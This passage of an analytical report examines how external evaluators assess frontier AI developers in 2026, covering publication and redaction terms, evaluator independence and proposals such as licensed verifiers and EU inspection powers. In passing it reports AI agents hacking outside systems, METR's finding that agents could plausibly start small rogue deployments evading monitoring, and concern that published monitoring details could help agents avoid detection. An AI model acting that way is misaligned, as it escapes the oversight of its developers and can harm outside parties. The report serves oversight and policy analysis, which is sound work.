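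OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said its inquiry had found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' public letter did not mention, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment.

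OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The firings could make employees more cautious either way, because even those who believe OpenAI may not know which conversations broke the rules. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang wrote on X that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening.

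That would deprive evaluators of a valuable source. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. In the earlier example with two senders, the evaluator learned much more from the safety team than from the communications staff.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and that only a costly signal could reassure employees. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI has instead signed an agreement with METR for embedded evaluation, but it does not guarantee that employees will talk to METR's staff as freely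 as before.

### Comparing the cases with the models

Of the predictions in the earlier table, the one about trade secrets fits these cases best. Anthropic and OpenAI both showed METR technical details that they withheld from the public. The dispute over the dismissals also began with a suspected leak of model designs, the kind of information a developer has most reason to guard.

The evidence is mixed on the models' prediction that developers will hide incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the July attack only after Hugging Face had made the attack public, but it says it did not know that its agents were responsible until July 20, the day before its announcement. In June, it had told METR about internal incidents that outsiders were unlikely to find. A developer that cared only about approval might do this if it expected METR to be suspicious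 of an empty list of incidents. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI shares some of METR's interest in catching dangerous behavior.

Readers cannot tell from these cases how much developers never showed evaluators. Suppose one developer has had six incidents and shares all of them, while another has had ten and shares the six mildest. An evaluator that checks the six records from each developer and finds them accurate could write identical reviews of the two. The Hugging Face investigators could estimate what was missing because they had the message board. An evaluator usually has no comparable record of the tests a developer ran but never mentioned. Most of the published cases also come from developers that agreed to cooperate, because when a developer refuses, an evaluator can review little beyond that developer's released models.

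## What external evaluators have been free to publish

The public learns only what an evaluator is free to publish, however much the developer shows the evaluator. During 2026, developers and evaluators negotiated several sets of publication terms, which differ in who approves the text, who can delete facts from it, and whether readers find out that something is missing.

### The Frontier Risk Report

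In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them very robust against security and monitoring.

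METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report's text, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

The companies still had a good deal of influence, because each could delete or anonymize any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a deletion only if it considered the deletion highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. According to a statement at the top of the report, the companies removed nothing else that was important to those conclusions. But they did remove some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark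 where, so readers have to take more of the argument on trust than METR did.

METR stands by its conclusions, but it also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful evaluator with guaranteed access might have dropped the weak claims too. The lack of comparisons probably matters more to readers, since a customer or regulator would want to know which company is the riskiest.

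In its most unusual concession, METR agreed that a company could leave the project for any reason before approving the use of its non-public information, and that METR would not reveal the company had ever taken part. METR says it offered this option out of concern for its working relationships. One reader commented under the report that METR needs those relationships more than the companies need to be evaluated.

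### What a company's absence reveals

Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. How much they can infer from a company's absence depends on whether the evaluator announces exits.

Suppose that 20 in 100 companies would get a bad private report. Half of all companies join, for reasons unrelated to their safety, and the 10 that get a bad report leave. If the evaluator hides exits, readers see only that 60 companies are missing. These are the 10 that left and the 50 that never joined, 10 of which would have had bad reports, so a missing company has a one in three chance of being bad. If the evaluator announces exits, readers can tell the two groups apart.

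| What the company did | Chance that it is bad, if exits are hidden | Chance that it is bad, if exits are announced |
|---|---|---|
| Joined and stayed | 0% | 0% |
| Never joined | 33% | 20% |
| Joined and left | 33% | 100% |

Hidden exits thus protect bad companies at the expense of companies that never joined, much as developers with no test results suffered in Dye's model. The protection shrinks as more companies take part. If 80 of the 100 companies join and 16 leave, 36 are missing, and 20 of those, or 56%, are bad. If all 100 join, every missing company is bad and hiding its exit achieves nothing. When most leading developers take part in an assessment, readers have good reason to be suspicious of a developer that doesn't.

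A company might also leave for an innocent reason, such as a dispute over trade secrets. If a tenth of the companies with good reports leave too, an announced exit means a 71% chance of a bad report (10 companies in 14), which is unfair to the four with good reports. Those four could explain why they left, but the companies with bad reports could give the same explanation.

A better argument for silent exits is that they attract participants. A company that hasn't yet seen its report has a 20% chance of a bad one. If the report is bad and exits are hidden, readers will put the chance that it is bad at only 33%. Their estimate will average about 7% if the company joins and 33% if it stays out. If exits are announced, the average is 20% either way, so even a small amount of staff time is a reason to decline.

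Announcing exits could therefore drive companies away. But if 50 companies in 100 join when exits are hidden, readers are better informed with announced exits as long as at least 17 still join, by the squared-error measure used earlier. This calculation counts only what readers learn, and leaves out the loss to companies that decline, which go without a private report that might have helped them fix something.

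In METR's project, a company with awkward results had less reason to leave than in this example, because it could stay and ask METR to delete or anonymize those results. So the fact that all four named companies stayed is only weak evidence that their private reports were good. METR did at least tell readers that companies could leave silently, which readers needed to know to take that possibility into account.

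### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In its published principles for assessors, it also asked for time to fix problems before publication (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

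In private negotiations, however, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them might take their secrets to rivals. Proposed remedies included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position toward some evaluators.

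Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

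These replies confirm that Anthropic wanted approval rights over some reports, but the account otherwise rests on unnamed sources. In its denial, OpenAI did not say how much it would treat as confidential. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a broad right to redact can come close to a right to approve the whole report.

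### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a substitute for full publication. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

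According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. METR had already commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions in its 2025 review and in its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

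Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the two sides agreed on the categories of redaction in advance, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The team can't share its work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they matter enough, as they would if a design made a model's reasoning harder to read.

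Anthropic has three tiers of terms for external evaluators, and METR's are the most generous. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. METR, in the third, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

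The tiers let a new evaluator prove itself, but they also let the company see how critical the evaluator is before deciding whether to promote it. An evaluator that hopes for a higher tier has the same motive to soften its reports as one that fears losing access.

METR seems better placed than most to resist such pressure because donors fund it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individuals, philanthropic organizations and public bodies among those donors. In August, METR announced commitments of about $71 million, raised in six months.

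Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not welcome findings that discourage adoption.

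### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive arrangement. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal system for monitoring AI agents, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used stayed in the building.

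OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether it had. Readers can't tell, then, whether the summary is short because METR and Redwood kept it general or because OpenAI removed something. Both evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

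In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, along with procedures for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, who take no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say publicly whether these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined.

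Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This could be a serious gap, since an experimental model ran most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee. The committee could press OpenAI's managers about a problem even if the public never hears of it.

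Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavorable.

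Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This keeps Apollo from publishing rumors as facts, and readers can learn something from a refusal, especially if Apollo can name the subject. The arrangement works less well if employees never raise a matter with Apollo. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who remembers the October dismissals may prefer to keep quiet.

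METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behavior in only one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

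Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

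The criticism of access seems justified. But the November terms for publication are clearly better than the summer pilot's, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who approves the text | Whether readers learn of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR ran it; companies chose whether to join | METR's donors | METR, but companies approve non-public facts | Only those METR judged highly relevant |
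| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no company money | OpenAI could redact the summary | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, as for other new evaluators | Not settled as of September |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves its staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

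### The case for secrecy

The companies have good reasons to keep some findings private. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents could help an intruder, or the agents themselves, avoid detection. For the same reason, a company can reasonably ask for time to repair a flaw before anyone describes it in public.

The fear of leaks is also plausible. METR holds the secrets of several competing AI developers, which makes it an obvious target, and it disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If leaks made developers more guarded, the public could learn less than it does under a strict confidentiality agreement.

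These are reasons to remove details or delay a report. They are much weaker reasons to hide that something was removed, because a rival or hacker would learn very little from a note saying that the company deleted a paragraph about training methods.

That note can help readers a lot. Suppose that out of 100 reports, companies delete a harmless trade secret from 40 and a damaging fact from 10, and leave the other 50 alone. If the deletions are invisible, readers have to assume that each report has a 10% chance of missing something damaging. If the deletions are marked, readers can trust the 50 untouched reports, and the chance for each of the others is 20%. If the evaluator can also object publicly, and does so whenever a deletion hides something damaging, readers know which ten reports to distrust. But an evaluator that lets half of those deletions pass, to stay on good terms with the companies,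 will object to only five. Each of the 45 redacted reports it doesn't object to still has an 11% chance of missing something damaging.

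## Proposals for changing the incentives

Marking redactions helps readers interpret a report, but the developer still decides who writes the report and what information the writer sees. Reformers have also proposed changing what evaluators can check, who chooses and pays them, the consequences of lying, and what a developer promises before it knows its results.

### What evaluators can check

Developers and evaluators both have secrets that the other side has some use for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, define this problem with sets. P is the information that a party wants to keep private, and R is the information it needs from the other party. A mutual privacy problem exists when

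P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator) and P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer)

both contain something.

The developer's secrets include the model's weights, its training methods and the details of its safeguards, and the evaluator's secrets include its test questions. A developer that records the questions can train its model on them, and questions about hacking or weapons may be dangerous if they leak. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers, so a private test of the kind Truong and colleagues recommend stays private only if the developer doesn't look at the questions.

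Some of these conflicts have simple remedies. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing about it. If the developer couldn't reassign identifiers, an evaluator could confirm that the version it tested is the one on sale. SecureBio keeps some of its tasks to itself and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A large gap would suggest that the other tasks had leaked into training.

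Other remedies need cryptography or special hardware. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Google DeepMind's staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. The models of verifiable disclosure predict that such tools will help developers prove good results. The tools won't reveal tests or incidents that a developer never mentions, and hiding the prompts also prevents the developer from pointing out faulty ones.

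Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an auditor checked for itself. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

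Suppose one model in five is dangerous, an AAL-1 audit catches half of the dangerous ones, and an AAL-2 audit catches 90%. After a clean audit, the chance that a model is dangerous is 11% at AAL-1 and 2% at AAL-2. Readers who don't know the level can't tell these apart, so the developer has little reason to pay for the stricter audit. The levels could also mislead because they describe how thorough the audit was, and a company might advertise them as safety grades. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding, which can happen within days of an update.

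### Who chooses and pays

Several proposals would have governments set safety goals and license private organizations to certify that developers meet them. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and a related plan by Dean Ball. Its supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than agencies do and that competition will keep their standards up to date. The Institute for Law and AI and MINT Research describe these measures:

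| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act: the largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Illinois | SB 315: frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries | Signed on July 6, 2026; audits required from January 1, 2028 |
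| Connecticut | Pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California | SB 813: a liability shield for developers that meet an accredited private body's standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Virginia | A state commission is to study licensed verifiers | Study ordered |

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

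The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The theory of paid certifiers supports this objection, since competition can make verifiers more willing to inflate results. The state's power to revoke a verifier's license helps only if someone detects the inflation, and the threat of revocation did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest. A liability shield makes the problem worse, since a lenient verifier then helps the developer in court as well as with the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

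The Institute for Law and AI would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by underestimating it. In the earlier launch example, the highest added risk the developer would accept fell from 5% to 1% when its share of the harm rose from a tenth to half. Making the developer insure another 40% of the harm would also lower the limit to 1%, provided the insurer raised the premium for an early launch by the expected increase in payouts. But if the insurer can't tell that the early launch is riskier, the premium won't change and the limit will stay at 5%.

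An insurer needs honest information from the developer as much as any evaluator does. It also gets little feedback about rare disasters. An insurer that ignored a 1% yearly risk would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. No insurer could cover the largest harms. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that, because nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, governments need the power to stop dangerous work beforehand. Insurance seems better suited to moderate, frequent harms.

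Companies could pay for evaluations through a common fund without choosing their evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would select, pay and rotate the assessors. If five companies paid equal shares and one withdrew over a report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, whereas an evaluator under direct contract with that company would lose the whole fee.

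This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat reform, though nobody has tested it on AI developers. Its main weakness is that companies would still control access, so an assessor paid by the fund would still have a reason to soften its report. Companies could also leave the fund together, unless a law required them to pay.

Relying on donors avoids fees but raises other doubts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluators depend on charities and staff with close ties to the AI industry. These ties are a good reason for evaluators to disclose their donors' investments, though they don't show that any particular report is biased. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Because so few people are qualified, long waiting periods would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

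### What silence means

On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories ask for access similar to that of a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after unflattering findings. Evaluators would disclose the terms of their work and their access. Companies could redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.

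On October 14, METR proposed its own conditions, which according to Reuters included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also said that month, as quoted in Mother Jones, that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to the company's code and infrastructure as an employee.

In Dye's model, companies with bad results can hide among those with no results. An evaluator that lists what it asked for and didn't get makes this harder. The time limit on redactions probably helps less, because a developer that hides a flaw for six months may by then have gained most of what it wanted from the launch. The exception for intellectual property could also cover a lot of information. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can be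 relevant to judging a model's risks.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard turns some of these ideas into a checklist. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published how it applies the standard. Developers can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they can't use redactions to conceal unfavorable findings. SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions, and whether it had enough access to reach them. These principles are hard to reconcile with SecureBio's current terms with Anthropic, which must approve what SecureBio publishes.

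A visible statement about redactions is useful even when the terms of the review are poor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or redacted any part of it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to only minor changes.

However, readers see such a statement only if the developer allows the review to be published. Suppose a developer commissions ten reviews and vetoes the two that are critical. Each of the other eight can include a true statement that nothing is missing from it. Announcing each review when it starts would reveal that two were never published, much as registering medical trials reveals unpublished trials.

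AEF-1 also has gaps in its rules on conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who has just left the company, or is about to join it, can answer no. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's public offering was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No". METR apparently disclosed the talks anyway. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar rule.

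The standard requires evaluators to disclose a stake held by a competitor of the developer they assess, but it does not bar the competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator controlled by a competitor would more likely be too harsh than too lenient, and a ban only on ties to the developer would not prevent this.

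No checklist can stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will cost it the next invitation. A legal right of access could.

### What lying costs

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the grounds for a fine include giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model.

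A developer with a turnover of €50 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion. By the earlier inspection formula, a fine of that size deters a lie worth €300 million only if the chance of being caught and fined in full is at least 20%. That chance depends on what inspectors can see. Under draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, commented on in April, the Commission could access model weights and hosting infrastructure, and would get every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are expected to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune (2026).

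It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use its powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the tests involved outside the law.

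The main argument against harsher consequences is that they may discourage disclosure. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside systems, and if disclosing an incident leads to an investigation, the next developer may keep quiet. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public knows about the hacking only because the companies chose to reveal it. This is somewhat overstated, since Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own systems, but the public does depend on developers to disclose incidents that stay inside the company.

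Suppose that telling an evaluator about an incident is worth 3 to a developer, because the evaluator's advice helps prevent a worse one. Publicity about the incident harms the developer by 2, and there is a 40% chance the incident will come out even if the developer hides it. The developer gains 1 by sharing (3 − 2) and loses 0.8 on average by hiding (0.4 × 2), so it shares. Now suppose the law adds a fine of 4 for the incident itself. The developer then loses 3 by sharing (3 − 2 − 4) but only 2.4 on average by hiding (0.4 × 6), so it hides.

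A separate penalty for concealment restores sharing if the penalty is above 1.5, but it has to be above 24 if the chance of discovery is only 10%. Lawmakers can therefore avoid much of the harm by punishing concealment more heavily than the incidents and by making discovery likely. Kartik and colleagues' result on costly disclosure supports the same conclusion.

Under mandatory access, an inspector can read the incident log without relying on the developer to volunteer its contents. But the developer still decides what to investigate and write down, and may avoid tests whose results an inspector could read. Inspectors can require particular tests, but only those that somebody has thought of. They would also learn less if engineers answered their questions narrowly instead of pointing out what worried them. For serious dangers, mandatory access still seems worth these drawbacks, because voluntary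 sharing is least reliable when the developer has most to hide.

The United States has no comparable federal power. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers' reports would at least reach federal overseers.

### What developers promise in advance

Developers now mostly decide when to bring in external evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A developer can therefore skip an assessment when it expects bad news, and nobody outside the company will know that one was due.

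If reports were due on a fixed schedule, a missing one would be noticeable. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own stated safety claims. One of the claims in Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A developer that has committed to a claim like this can't easily redefine success after seeing the results. It can still choose claims that are easy to defend, so evaluators need a say in choosing them.

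The most prominent promise so far is an accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

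In theory, a promise helps the receiver only if the sender can't reinterpret it later. The pledge to hire an auditor, as reported, lets the company choose the auditor, and a company can fulfill the pledge by hiring a lenient one for a narrow task. OpenAI already presents its November assessments as fulfilling the accord, and thezvi finds this plausible.

Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the six companies in the accord have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may sign contracts with their auditors a month before those standards are set.
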